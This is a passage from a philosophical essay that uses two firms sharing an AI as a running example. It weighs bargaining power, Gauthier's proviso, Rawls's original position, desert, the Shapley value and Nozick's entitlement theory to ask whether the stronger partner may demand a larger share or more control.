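Messina and Wiens make the same point against Moehler using an example with two people, Rowan and Collins. Nash's solution would give Rowan three quarters of the goods, and another rule would give Rowan three eighths, which is still better than fighting. It is rational for Rowan to accept three eighths if Rowan believes that Collins will stick to the second rule, and for Collins to accept a quarter if Collins believes that Rowan will stick to Nash's. Self-interest can determine which terms are stable,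 but not which of them to choose.

Something else has to determine the choice. A known difference in power could do so if both parties focus on it, but so could an equal split or the terms the firms have used for three years. In a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden gives the example of drivers at a crossroads. They let whoever arrived first go first because they have learned that others do the same, and they come to see breaches of the custom as unfair. They don't need to work out what they would have agreed in a bargain. Binmore agrees that conventions develop gradually, but replies that fairness norms have a special structure.

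If Sugden is right, the 50/50 split might last simply because both firms are used to it. The bargaining experiments described earlier suggest that people respond to both power and equal division, so neither is the only natural basis for a split.

The argument is stronger once A could get more than 50 alone, because a principle that kept the old split would then break down, as predicted in the second step. Even then, the argument shows only that A must get at least its fallback. Anything Nash's formula gives A beyond that would need another justification.

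### What each party brings to the bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier also tries to derive morality from self-interest, but he excludes some kinds of bargaining strength. He imagines masters who free their slaves and expect them to keep serving voluntarily, on terms based on their old positions. Once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to comply. Gauthier concludes that a bargain among rational people will be stable only if it starts from positions that nobody reached by taking advantage of the others.

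Gauthier's *proviso* excludes such advantages. It is adapted from John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?*, the proviso forbids people to worsen the situation of others except to avoid worsening their own. Failing to make someone better off does not count as worsening their situation. Gauthier judges whether I have worsened your situation by comparing it with what you could have expected in my absence, which is close to the no-interaction baseline.

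The proviso fixes the *initial bargaining position*, meaning what each party brings to the table. The parties then divide only what cooperation adds. Koons (1994) describes the result as a division that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible, measured from a state of nature without coercion. In the version of the formula that Binmore sets out, each party first claims the most it could get without pushing the other below its starting point. Its relative concession is then

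(claim − share) / (claim − starting point)

and the parties choose the division that makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible. If the firms start from 10 and 10, each can claim 90, and a 50/50 split requires each to concede 40 out of a possible 80. If they start from 40 and 10, A can claim 90 and B only 60, and at 65/35 each concedes 25 out of 50. The firms concede half in both cases, so the dispute comes down to whether A brings 40 to the table or 10.

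A has a good argument for 40. B could get 10 alone before the project and can still get 10 now, and it has received 50 a year in the meantime. A has not made B worse off. At most, A has failed to share an improvement in its own position. A can also argue that people usually bring to a new deal whatever they fairly gained from the last one. A worker who learned a trade in one job may ask for higher pay in the next, and the old employer has no claim on the difference.

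B can answer that the proviso is only half of Gauthier's theory. Gauthier lets people keep what they bring to the bargain because they would have had it without each other, and has them share what they produce together. Without B, A would be getting 10, so the other 30 comes from cooperation, and the first contract failed to divide it. Letting A start from 40 gives it all 30 before the bargaining begins.

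Suppose, following B's reading, that the firms treat the 30 as a joint product and agree that A will pay B half of it if they part. Each would then have 25 alone. The surplus is 50, and the new bargain gives 50/50. B's demand even passes A's own test, because A would have 25 after paying, which is more than the 10 it would have had without B.

B's reading seems to fit Gauthier's reasons better, at least where the first contract didn't assign the gain. If the contract gave A a copy of the software, the firms have already divided that part of the product, and A can fairly bring it to the second bargain. The analogy with the worker also depends on what the earlier deal covered, since an employer who teaches a trade may have paid lower wages in return. Still, Gauthier's theory is about a single bargain made before cooperation starts, so applying it to a second one takes some interpretation.

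The proviso helps B more clearly if B closed its research group and its fallback dropped from 10 to 2. B would then start below where it would have been without A, and the proviso gives a reason to put it back at 10. A could object that B chose to close the group. That objection is weak if A asked B to close it to avoid duplicating work, and stronger if A advised against it.

The proviso is less useful when A misuses its say over the AI. In the earlier example, A's choice of projects left B with only 26, but the proviso does not forbid that choice, because B would have had only 10 without A. To object, B would have to rely on the duty to keep agreements in good faith, which Gauthier defends separately.

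Some of those who want shares to follow power criticize Gauthier's starting point. Binmore finds the arguments for it *ad hoc* and doubts that a theorist can select a starting position, since the circumstances of the bargain ought to determine it. According to Messina and Wiens, Moehler rejects Gauthier's proposal because it is insensitive to what the parties can do. These objections have some force, because if A can get 40 alone, saying that it brought only 10 does not make it weaker. But A's threat to leave guarantees it only 40. The firms still have to divide the rest, and Gauthier's distinction gives them a reason to prefer some divisions to others.

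### Whether mutual advantage is justice

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry objects to the whole approach. He contrasts justice as mutual advantage with *justice as impartiality*, which looks for terms that people could accept whatever their bargaining strength, and argues that mutual advantage is not a theory of justice at all. People usually appeal to justice when someone stronger could get away with taking more, and a theory that adjusts the terms to fit that strength leaves the weaker side with nothing to appeal to. Under such a theory, someone with nothing to offer and no power to do harm would have no claims. The theory describes something closer to a truce, which the parties will want to revise whenever one of them gets stronger.

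B objects to 65/35 because B has done its half of the work and kept its promises, and the AI is as productive as ever. If the only reason for the new terms is that a breakup would hurt B more, B may have to accept them, but A has not shown that they are fair.

Defenders of mutual advantage reply that impartial terms are worthless if nobody has a reason to follow them. Moore, discussing Gauthier, notes that self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so a theorist who shows that moral rules serve our interests can easily explain why we would act on them. Barry answers that people also want to be able to justify their conduct to others on terms those others could not reasonably reject. That desire is real, but it varies from person to person, and a company under pressure from shareholders, or a state, may have less of it than a friend would.

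An impartial judge might well keep the split at 50/50, and A would still be 10 a year better off than it would be alone, so self-interest is enough to make it comply. A's lack of any other motive to comply becomes a serious problem only when its fallback rises above its fair share. If A could get 60 alone, a 50/50 split would leave it 10 a year worse off. B would then have to rely on A caring that much about being able to justify itself, or on a contract that would make A lose at least as much by leaving.

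## Rawls's objection to shares based on threat advantage

Three decades before Barry, the American philosopher John Rawls made a similar complaint about Braithwaite's (1955) lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Braithwaite tried to show that mathematics could help settle a practical moral dispute. In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats. Each disturbs the other, and they want a fair way to divide up the evenings.

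Braithwaite first assigned numbers to each man's preferences. The table uses the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021).

| What happens in an evening | Worth to Luke | Worth to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play at once | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man would most like to play while the other is silent. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, while Matthew's is neither playing. Braithwaite supposed that both would play if they failed to agree. Matthew minds the noise less, so he would suffer less if that happened. Rawls calls this a *threat advantage*.

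Braithwaite needed a common unit to compare the two men's gains, and Suppes (1958) describes his method in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible whatever the other man does, and a second strategy, which most limits what the other man can get. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from the first to the second while the other man stayed cautious. With the figures above, Luke would gain about 0.37 on his scale and Matthew about 0.31 on his, so one point on Matthew's scale counts as 1.2 points on Luke's.

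The fair division then gives both men the same gain over an evening of noise. If Luke plays alone on a fraction t of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, this means

1/2 + t/2 = 1.2 × (8/9 − 7t/9)

The left side is Luke's average gain and the right side is Matthew's, in Luke's units. The solution is t = 17/43, so Matthew gets 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke gets 17.

Suppes doubts that two neighbours would care much about a unit defended mostly on geometrical grounds. But Matthew's advantage doesn't depend on that unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also does better than Luke under Nash's solution and Gauthier's. From the same starting point, Nash's solution gives Luke one evening in 14, and Gauthier's formula gives him four in 11.

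The starting point, meaning what happens if the two men make no deal, matters much more. If it is silence and Braithwaite's unit is kept, the same calculation gives Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. This reverses Braithwaite's division, even though both men enjoy playing as much as before.

### What Rawls thought had gone wrong

Rawls answered Braithwaite in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (1958). Suppose Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays violin sonatas at the same time. Luke then has nothing to offer Matthew in return for a quiet evening, so by Braithwaite's method it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls accepted that such calculations might describe how rational egoists behave, but denied that anyone could derive fairness from them while taking the parties' preferences and positions as given.

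Rawls repeated the objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He argued that principles of justice must rank people's competing claims by relevant facts about them other than their social position or their ability to intimidate others. Trial by combat also produces a ranking, because one side wins, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning.

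A could accept all this and reply that it has not intimidated anyone. Matthew's trumpet ruins Luke's evening, whereas A would only stop working with B, and B would still have the 10 it could get before they met. This difference answers the charge of coercion, but A's request still relies on its position, and Rawls excludes that too. However, his argument here is brief, and he assumes the claim about threat advantage.

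Rawls thought Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable status quo from which to bargain. In *A Theory of Justice* he offers one, a thought experiment called the *original position*, which he calls "the appropriate initial status quo".

### Why the original position hides current power

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, gives a fuller argument, starting from familiar ideas about contracts. A fair agreement excludes force, threats and fraud, and gives no one an unfair bargaining advantage. But people make everyday agreements in a society whose laws and property arrangements have already made some of them stronger than others. If they negotiated the basic rules of that society from their present positions, the rules would reflect the same advantages that rules of this kind ought to regulate.

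In the original position, representatives of free and equal citizens choose these rules from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about politics, economics and psychology, but not the class, race, sex, talents or beliefs of the people they represent. A representative could still threaten to hold out for better terms, but wouldn't know which terms were better for their client. The veil also reflects the ordinary conviction that rich people can't expect others to accept rules that favour the rich just because they themselves are rich.

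Rawls's reason for ignoring even honestly gained advantages is the way they accumulate. He argues that many separate agreements that each seem fair can, over a long period, concentrate wealth in a few hands and undermine the conditions for further fair agreements, even if nobody cheats. He therefore rejects a view he finds in Locke, that if people start with just holdings and make only fair exchanges, the result is also just. He thinks a society needs standing rules, such as inheritance laws that keep property from becoming too concentrated, to preserve what he calls *background justice*. He compares these rules to the draft in professional sports, which is part of fair competition and doesn't interfere with it.

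Rawls says this separates his theory from those of Buchanan and Gauthier, in which people's basic rights depend partly on historical accidents. The history of A and B is a small example of the accumulation he worries about, since a fair deal that both firms kept has left them unequal.

### The benchmark for mutual advantage

Rawls still wants cooperation to benefit everyone, so he needs a benchmark for that benefit. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, identifies the benchmark as an equal division. Terms are mutually advantageous in Rawls's sense if everyone does better than they would under equality. Doing better than they do now isn't enough, because present holdings may reflect unequal bargaining power that past injustices created.

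A 65/35 split looks different depending on the benchmark. Both firms gain 25 over their fallbacks, which are 40 for A and 10 for B, but compared with an equal division of the 100, A gains 15 and B loses 15.

Rawls's benchmark also differs from the no-interaction baseline. The difference doesn't show in the running example because each firm could get 10 before they met. Suppose instead that A could get 30 alone and B could get 10. Splitting the surplus from those baselines would give A 60 and B 40. Rawls gives no weight to how well people would do in a state of nature, which he thinks we can't know and wouldn't need even if we could. If his argument applies to A and B, it therefore excludes the strength A brought to the partnership as well as the strength A gained there. Anyone who wants to exclude only the strength gained in the partnership needs a further reason.

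An equal benchmark still leaves room for unequal shares when they raise the total. Suppose A will take on extra work for the joint project only if it gets a bonus:

| Terms | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, no extra work | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Small bonus for A | 65 | 60 | 125 |
| Large bonus for A | 85 | 54 | 139 |

Either bonus leaves both firms better off than equality would. Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, selects the small bonus. In one of his arguments for the principle, we start at equality and move through the options for as long as both sides gain. We would stop at the small bonus, because moving to the large one would leave B with 6 less.

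Otsuka objects that nothing justifies taking the options in that order. A could compare equality directly with the large bonus, which is better than equality for both, and then complain that it would lose 20 by moving back to the small one. Otsuka thinks it is better to argue that the large bonus is hard to justify to B. B would be behind A even with the small bonus, and the large one would put A further ahead and leave B worse off than the small one would.

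Otsuka also considers cases where different arrangements would put different people at the bottom. In one example, a society can specialise in information technology or in manufacturing. Information technology would pay people with mathematical talent $75,000 and people with manual skill $50,000, and manufacturing would reverse these figures. The worst-off group gets $50,000 either way, so the difference principle favours neither option, although the people in that group would prefer the other one. Otsuka argues that the arrangement must be justified to these particular people, who could have done better. The owners of a shared AI face the same problem if it can work first in A's field or in B's. If both plans are equally productive and the firms choose A's, B can complain about the choice as well as the resulting gap.

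### A's request behind the veil

In an original position applied to a partnership, representatives of the two firms would choose a rule for all future revisions of the shares rather than negotiate A's present request. They would know that a joint AI can strengthen one partner more than the other, that partners can leave, and that people work harder when they benefit from the result. They would not know which firm they represented or which would end up with the better engineers.

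If the representatives adopted a rule that divided the gains by bargaining power, the stronger firm would get 65 and the weaker one 35. The total would still be 100, so the weaker firm would get nothing in return for its loss. A representative who might be acting for that firm has good reason to prefer 50/50, though a gambler might not mind the risk. The same reasoning applies to the case in which B closed its research group and its fallback dropped to 2. B's dependence would give A no claim to a larger share, because the representatives wouldn't know which firm would become dependent.

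A bonus that raises the total is easier to defend. Rawls accepts unequal pay that covers the cost of training, draws people into responsible posts or encourages them to work. The small bonus in the table would qualify, but A's request for 65 does not qualify because A offers no extra work in return.

The hard case is when A's fallback is 60. If B agrees to give A 60, B keeps 40, and if it refuses, it gets 10. The payment helps B, the weaker firm, but only because A would otherwise leave. If that were enough to make the terms just, any sufficiently credible threat would justify the terms it secured. Rawls largely avoids this difficulty by assuming that nearly everyone will comply with just principles. On that assumption, A would stay for 50. Real firms may not comply, and B might be wise to pay. But B would be paying for A's cooperation and would not have to concede that 60 was A's fair share.

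The representatives would probably guard their say in decisions more closely than their share of the benefits. Rawls puts equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains, and he worries that large fortunes will undermine political equality. A firm with the casting vote can use it to become even stronger, so representatives who didn't know which firm they served might allow some firms extra money but not extra votes.

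### Whether the argument covers firms and states

Rawls's argument may not apply to A and B at all. He designed his principles for the *basic structure* of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions and how they fit together. People are born into a society and normally spend their whole lives there, and its institutions affect their prospects, their ambitions and even which talents they develop. Rawls warns against assuming that principles for the basic structure will also suit the associations within it. Those associations raise questions of *local justice*, which he leaves to be treated separately, as he does justice between countries.

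A could use this against B. Once the background rules are just, Rawls leaves people and associations free to pursue their own ends, and he accepts whatever distribution results. The two firms chose to work together, can stop working together, and are subject to the same tax and competition laws. If those laws are just, A can say that a 65/35 split is no more suspect than any other price two firms agree on.

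B's best reply comes from the 1958 paper, in which Rawls applied his principles to practices in general, including markets and games. He used "person" to cover nations, business firms and churches as well as human beings. He also evidently thought it unfair to divide Luke and Matthew's evenings by threat advantage, though they are two neighbours rather than a society. His objection to Braithwaite therefore has a wider scope than the theory he later built on it.

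The 1958 paper also describes a procedure that suits the firms better than a full veil of ignorance. People who already take part in a practice agree on principles for judging complaints about it. They know their present circumstances, but the principles will also bind them in future ones they can't foresee. A could propose the power-tracking view only if it accepted that B might use it later. This would deter A if the firms' fortunes could easily reverse. If A is confident of staying ahead, it can propose the rule at little risk, and only a thicker veil would prevent it from doing so.

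Before states can divide a benefit equally, they must decide who the equal parties are. Pogge's *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* compares Rawls's domestic theory, in which the parties represent individual people, with his later international one, in which they represent whole peoples. Suppose a country of 90 million and a country of 10 million share an AI. Dividing the benefit equally between peoples gives each country half, while dividing it equally between individuals gives the larger country nine tenths. Neither division depends on which country has become stronger, but they differ so much that appealing to equality won't settle the shares.

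The case for ignoring A's new strength also gets better as the AI gains influence and becomes harder to avoid. If A and B use their AI to plan deliveries, dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, and its charter is an ordinary contract. Now suppose the AI comes to decide who gets loans, jobs and medical treatment throughout a country. People would grow up under its decisions without ever having agreed to them, and those decisions would shape their prospects much as laws do. Rawls's reasons for regulating the basic structure would then apply to the charter. There is no precise point at which this happens. Rawls deliberately leaves the boundary of the basic structure vague, because a sharp definition might prejudge what future conditions require.

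B would not necessarily benefit. Citizens are the equals in Rawls's mature theory, and fair rules for an AI this powerful might transfer control from both firms to people who own no part of either. If B relies on the equality of citizens to resist A's request, it may have trouble defending its own half.

### Bargaining power in accepted institutions

Bargaining power affects the terms of many ordinary deals. Workers with other job offers get higher wages, unions win more when a strike would be costly, and sellers in a hurry accept lower prices for their houses. Most people don't think every such deal is unjust, so a critic of Rawls can ask why A's deal should be considered unjust.

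A deeper version of the objection comes from the argument from mutual advantage. Rawls also believes that cooperation should benefit everyone, so he has to explain how it can do so when shares don't reflect differences in power.

Rawls can answer the point about institutions without condemning house sales. Hard bargaining over a house is acceptable partly because other rules and other buyers limit what anyone can gain by it. Employment law sets similar limits on bargaining over wages. This defence works for A only if something also limits A's power over B. The new terms would look like an ordinary price if B could easily find another partner, but the comparison with a house sale is much weaker if A is the only possible partner and each renegotiation makes A stronger for the next.

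As for the deeper objection, A already does better under a 50/50 split than by leaving, so everyone can benefit from terms that don't follow bargaining power. In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, Fisher and McClennen (2011) develop this idea into an argument for the difference principle that doesn't use the veil of ignorance. The parties start from an equal division, on the ground that differences in talent are morally arbitrary. They then move to an unequal division if it makes everyone better off. There may be several such divisions that leave no further gain for all to share, and the parties choose the most equal of these. Fisher and McClennen argue that this requires a model of bargaining based on rational cooperation rather than threat advantage.

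With a fixed 100 to divide, that argument leaves A and B at 50/50. A should respond by denying that its new strength is arbitrary, since its engineers worked for it. Rawls denies that people deserve their native talents, but a firm that worked on a project may still seem to have a stronger claim than a neighbour who happens not to mind noise.

### An imagined agreement and a real one

A may also ask why it should care what imaginary representatives would have agreed to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in a 1973 review of Rawls's work. Even if someone would have sold me a painting last year, I can't demand it today on those terms. A and B also have an actual contract, which allows A to end the arrangement.

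Rawls agrees that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. He calls the original position a "device of representation", meaning that it models the conditions we consider fair and the reasons we consider relevant. If A thinks the veil hides something that ought to count, it can say what that is and why. The hypothetical agreement only helps the firms see what follows from convictions they already hold, so a firm that doesn't share those convictions has no reason to accept the result.

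This reply limits how the firms can use the argument. Rawls respects the legitimate expectations that people form under just public rules, so B can't cite the original position to cancel a clause that it knowingly signed. If the contract gives A a copy of the software, for example, A keeps it. But A's right to end the contract is only a right to leave, so it doesn't entitle A to 65 if A stays. The contract doesn't specify what A should get in that case, so A and B need a reason from outside it.

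The firms' first negotiation also came closer to Rawls's conditions than their second. Both had a fallback of 10 when they agreed to split the proceeds equally, and if neither could tell which of them the AI would strengthen, neither could shape the terms to benefit from being the stronger firm. A now knows that it is the stronger firm and is asking for a rule that favours the stronger firm.

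## Whether the stronger principal deserves the gain

A could answer Rawls that it deserves better terms because its engineers worked for its new strength. To support this claim, A has to point to something it has done that makes a larger share fitting, whereas to press its bargaining power it only has to be able to leave.

### The parts of a desert claim

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, most philosophers think a claim of desert has three parts: a deserver, the treatment deserved, and a *desert base*, which is the fact about the deserver that makes the treatment deserved. Here the deserver is A and the treatment is either another 15 a year or more control over the AI, but A still has to name the base.

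Desert differs from entitlement, which comes from rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a grandfather who leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The rich grandchild is entitled to the money, but the poor one may deserve some of it. A's contract may likewise entitle it to things it doesn't deserve and omit things it does.

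Two principles limit what can count as a base for desert. Under the *Aboutness Principle*, a person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person. Under the *Responsibility Principle*, the person must also be responsible for that fact. The second is more controversial. If a restaurant makes its customers ill with spoiled food, the customers deserve compensation even though they weren't responsible for getting ill.

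That counterexample concerns a harm, so the principle may still hold for rewards. If it does, A can't claim a reward for customer data that piled up without anyone at A trying to collect it. B could still claim compensation if A had persuaded it to close its research group.

### What A could cite

A can't justify taking the gain by pointing to the money and data it supplied to build the AI, unless it supplied more than it had promised. B also contributed, and the firms agreed to a 50/50 split in return for both contributions. A has received its half every year, so the gain would be a second payment for the same contribution.

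The risk A took when it signed is also a weak reason to give it a larger share. Both firms could have lost their investment, and both accepted half the proceeds as the reward for that risk. A has a better claim if it later took a risk that B avoided. Suppose A kept paying for its own research group while B closed its group to save money. That would help explain why A stayed at 10 when B dropped to 2, but not why A rose to 40.

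Skill bears more directly on the rise. Both firms had access to the same AI for three years, but only A became able to earn 40 alone. If A's engineers studied the system in the evenings at A's expense, the first agreement didn't compensate A for that effort. If they learned while doing the work A owed the joint project, their skill is harder to separate from the project's contribution to it.

A's strongest claim to deserve the gain rests on its own later investment. Suppose A spent some of its half of the revenue on its own servers and researchers, which improved its fallback, while B paid its half out to shareholders.

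Even so, A may claim too much credit for the last step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Michael Boylan in which one person receives a puzzle already 80% complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80% of it. People tend to credit the first with completing the puzzle, although the second did four times as much work. If A's investment added the last 10 to a gain that the joint project had mostly produced, A deserves credit for the 10.

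A deserves the returns on its own servers, but that doesn't by itself justify a larger share of the joint project's income. A would collect those returns by leaving. If it stays, the servers add nothing to the project, which still brings in 100. To claim more of the 100, A has to argue that what it could earn alone is part of what it contributes to the partnership.

### The Shapley value

A could support that argument with the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the parties join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the amount its arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

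*Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) gives a reason to treat the Shapley value as a measure of fair pay. It is the only rule for dividing output under which each party's share depends only on its own contribution, parties in symmetrical positions get equal shares, and the shares add up to the whole output.

| | Credit if A joins first | Credit if B joins first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
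| A, at signing | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| B, at signing | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| A, with its new fallback | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| B, with A's new fallback | 60 | 10 | 35 |

When two parties divide money, the Shapley value gives the same split as Nash's solution. A can therefore present 65 as the measure of its contribution as well as the result of hard bargaining.

But A adds 90 by joining B in both cases, so it is no more useful to B than before. Because A can now earn 40 alone, B adds only 60 by joining A, down from 90. B does the same work as it did, and its credit drops only because A needs it less. This is hard to reconcile with the Aboutness Principle, since the relevant change is in A. Rawls similarly argues in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody thinks people become less deserving when demand for their abilities falls.

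The second calculation also credits A with all the results of B's past work. The column in which A joins first is meant to show what A can do without B, but A can earn 40 without B only because it worked with B for three years. If B had never been there, A would be earning 10, and the Shapley value would still be 50/50.

We can also apply the Shapley value to the gain of 30 itself. If neither firm could have produced any of it without the other, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 30, so each is credited with the average, 15. Adding 15 to each firm's original fallback gives 25 each and a 50/50 split, as on B's reading of Gauthier.

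More generally, let c be the part of the 30 that belongs to A's credit, and give B credit for the rest. The fallbacks are then 10 + c and 40 − c, and the formula gives

A's share = 35 + c

A gets 65 only if c is 30, which means that B contributed nothing to the gain.

Suppose 10 of the 30 came from A's later investment and the other 20 from the joint project. If A is credited with the 10 and half of the 20, c is 20 and the split is 55/45. Leaving out the 20 gives A a corrected fallback of 20 against B's 10, which also leads to 55/45 and would be simpler to write into a contract. Either way, A's own investment supports 5 of the extra 15 A wants, and it supports those 5 only if A's earning power outside the project should count at all.

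### Products that nobody made alone

It may be impossible to show that exactly 10 of the gain came from A's investment. In his 1982 New York Review of Books essay *Just Deserts*, Sen doubted that people can claim what they have personally produced when production is interdependent, as it nearly always is. Bruenig (2012), in *Further rebuttal of just desert theory*, quotes Sen's remark that there is no obvious way to decide that "this much" of the output came from a particular input.

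Economists often use an input's *marginal product*, the amount by which output would fall without it. In the passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read*, Sen accepts that marginal product helps people decide how to use additional resources, but denies that it shows which resource produced what.

Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott. Green fertiliser alone makes a plant grow 2 inches taller, and Blue alone makes it grow 4 inches taller. Together they add 14 inches. Leaving out Green would reduce the growth by 10 inches and leaving out Blue would reduce it by 12, so their marginal products add up to 22 inches, although the plant gained only 14. The Shapley value gives Green 6 and Blue 8, which add up to 14. But these shares are averages, and no particular 6 inches of the growth came from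 Green.

A's investment may have worked in the same way. Suppose the investment alone would have raised A's fallback by 4, the know-how from the joint project alone would have raised it by 20, and together they raised it by 30. The investment's contribution could be counted as 4, 10 or the Shapley average of 7. If A gets credit for that contribution and half of the remainder, its share is 52, 55 or 53.5. Sen's objection therefore makes A's exact share uncertain, but in this example all three figures are well below 65.

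The result also depends on how one counts the contributors, and the Shapley value provides no neutral way to do that. If A and B are the only two, and each was essential to the whole gain, each gets 15. If A's money, A's engineers and B's data count as three essential inputs, each is credited with 10, so A gets 20. B could then recover some of that by splitting its own contribution into data and computing power.

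The economist Peter Bauer, whose book Sen was reviewing, replied in The New York Review of Books that it is "by no means obvious" why higher incomes for people who produce more should be unjust. Bauer also complained that Sen gave no standard for dividing joint products. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't help A, because A is asking to change the existing terms and needs a standard that supports the change.

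The philosopher Robert Nozick raises a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that Rawls's own view requires us to be able to identify individual contributions at least roughly. Rawls allows extra pay that encourages work that benefits the worst-off. But if nobody could separate one person's contribution from another's, nobody could know whom to pay or whether the extra output was worth the cost. Nozick adds that a marginal product is the difference an input makes, which isn't the same as what it causes to exist.

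Behrle accepts that we can measure such differences but denies that they determine what people deserve. In the main example, a hundred workers build a house that multiplies whatever they put inside it by a hundred. Each brings a little mud or thatch, and the house would still have gone up if any one of them had been absent. Then 99 of the workers bring in one bushel of wheat each, and the last brings ten. If each worker deserves the difference they make, the last deserves 1,000 bushels and the others 100 each. Behrle finds this ratio too unequal, because everyone helped to build the house and nobody gets credit for that in the calculation.

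The shared AI is like the house, except that it had only two builders and neither could have managed without the other. Under the Shapley value, B therefore got full credit for its part at signing. Three years later, A would keep what it has already learned even if B left, so a calculation based on today's fallbacks leaves out B's past work, much as Behrle's calculation leaves out the building of the house.

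A may object that B had the same AI and got less out of it, just as the other workers brought less wheat. Behrle considers a version of this objection, that the house helps everyone equally and so cancels out. The last worker would have none of their 1,000 bushels without their own wheat, and only ten without the house. Because removing either would eliminate nearly all the bushels, Behrle gives the builders as a group roughly half the credit. By the same reasoning, A deserves some credit for using the AI well, but can't claim the whole gain.

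### Rawls on desert and legitimate expectations

Even if the firms could measure their contributions, they might disagree about what to reward. Rawls points out that "to each according to his effort" and "to each according to his contribution" can require opposite things, and common sense gives no way to weigh them. If B's engineers worked longer hours but A's learned more, B will want to reward effort and A will want to reward contribution, and each can appeal to a familiar idea of fairness.

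Rawls also doubts that people deserve the advantages behind their contributions. Nobody deserves to be born with more talent, or into a family that encourages hard work. Even how hard people are willing to work depends partly on their abilities and the alternatives open to them. Since we can't separate effort from good fortune, Rawls calls the idea of rewarding people according to what they deserve "impracticable".

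Greenblum argues in *Distributive and Retributive Desert in Rawls* that, for Rawls, people don't deserve their place in the ranking of talents, so they can't use it to demand institutions that reward them for it. Some critics take Rawls to make a broader claim, that people can't deserve anything unless they also deserve everything that made it possible. On that reading, criminals wouldn't deserve punishment either, because they didn't choose their upbringing. The narrower claim is enough to create a problem for A, which wants a rule under which the stronger partner gets more.

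Part of the argument doesn't apply to firms, because they aren't born with talents. A hired its engineers and chose how to train them. But its success may also have depended on the AI's early projects happening to suit its market, and whether such luck should be corrected for is a separate question.

Rawls replaces desert with the *legitimate expectations* that people form under just rules. People who do what the rules reward are entitled to the reward, but this doesn't mean they are morally better than anyone else. Fans sometimes think the losing team deserved to win because it played better, but they still accept that the winners are entitled to the title.

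The first agreement gave each firm half the proceeds, and perhaps some rights if they parted. It had no clause giving more to whichever firm came to need the other less. Such a clause would entitle A to 65 even if luck had produced the whole gain. As it is, A can expect 50 for as long as the old terms last.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends Rawls in a different way. According to Hurka's *Desert* (2014), Scheffler argues that what people deserve depends only on facts about them, while whether their share of resources is just depends partly on facts about others. Hurka replies that desert can also depend on comparisons with others. A needs a comparison of this kind because, with only 100 to divide, it can't have another 15 unless B gives it up. A therefore has to show that it deserves more relative to B, as well as that it did good work.

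### Nozick's reply

Nozick thinks people can rightfully hold things they don't deserve, such as gifts. On his *entitlement theory*, a holding is just if its owner acquired it fairly or received it from someone who did, whether or not it matches anyone's merit, need or effort. He also denies that people must deserve their talents in order to deserve anything for using them.

This gives A a better argument than desert does. A can concede that it doesn't deserve its data, know-how or servers, but say that it broke no agreement to get them. If that is true, B can't demand them back just because A was lucky. But if the data belonged to the joint project and A copied it without permission, part of the 40 was never rightfully A's.

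But owning something doesn't entitle A to a particular share in return for cooperating. A may ask for 65, but B is free to refuse. Nozick accepts any terms people reach by voluntarily exchanging what they justly hold, so on his view either 65/35 or 50/50 would be just if both agreed to it.

A might reply that B gains more from the partnership, since B would lose more in a breakup. Nozick thinks the less talented probably do gain more when they cooperate with the more talented. He concludes only that we should be suspicious of anyone who restricts voluntary exchanges in the name of fairness. He explicitly doesn't conclude that the more talented should get more than those exchanges give them.

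Nozick also limits what owners may do with rightful property. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever they like. Nozick adds in a footnote that the case would be different if the owner's precautions had kept the hole from drying up. Losing a business partner is rarely as serious as dying of thirst, so the limit wouldn't help B in the running example. The limit could matter if A came to control the only AI that B's country could use to run its hospitals.

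Nozick's treatment of patents is more useful for an ordinary partnership. A patent doesn't initially deprive others of anything, because the invention wouldn't exist yet without the inventor. But someone else would probably have invented it eventually, so he suggests that patents should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. B's claim to credit for A's gain could expire in a similar way. If A would have reached 40 without B in another five years, B gave it a five-year head start, and after those five years A's no-interaction baseline would also be 40.

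### Deserving benefit and deserving a say

Even if A deserves more money, it may not deserve more control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people can deserve offices, as when a diligent official deserves promotion. But the philosopher Norman Daniels, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates who merits a job from what rewards should come with it. The most capable person may merit the post but not a higher salary than anyone else. By the same logic, meriting a bonus doesn't have to mean meriting a more powerful post.

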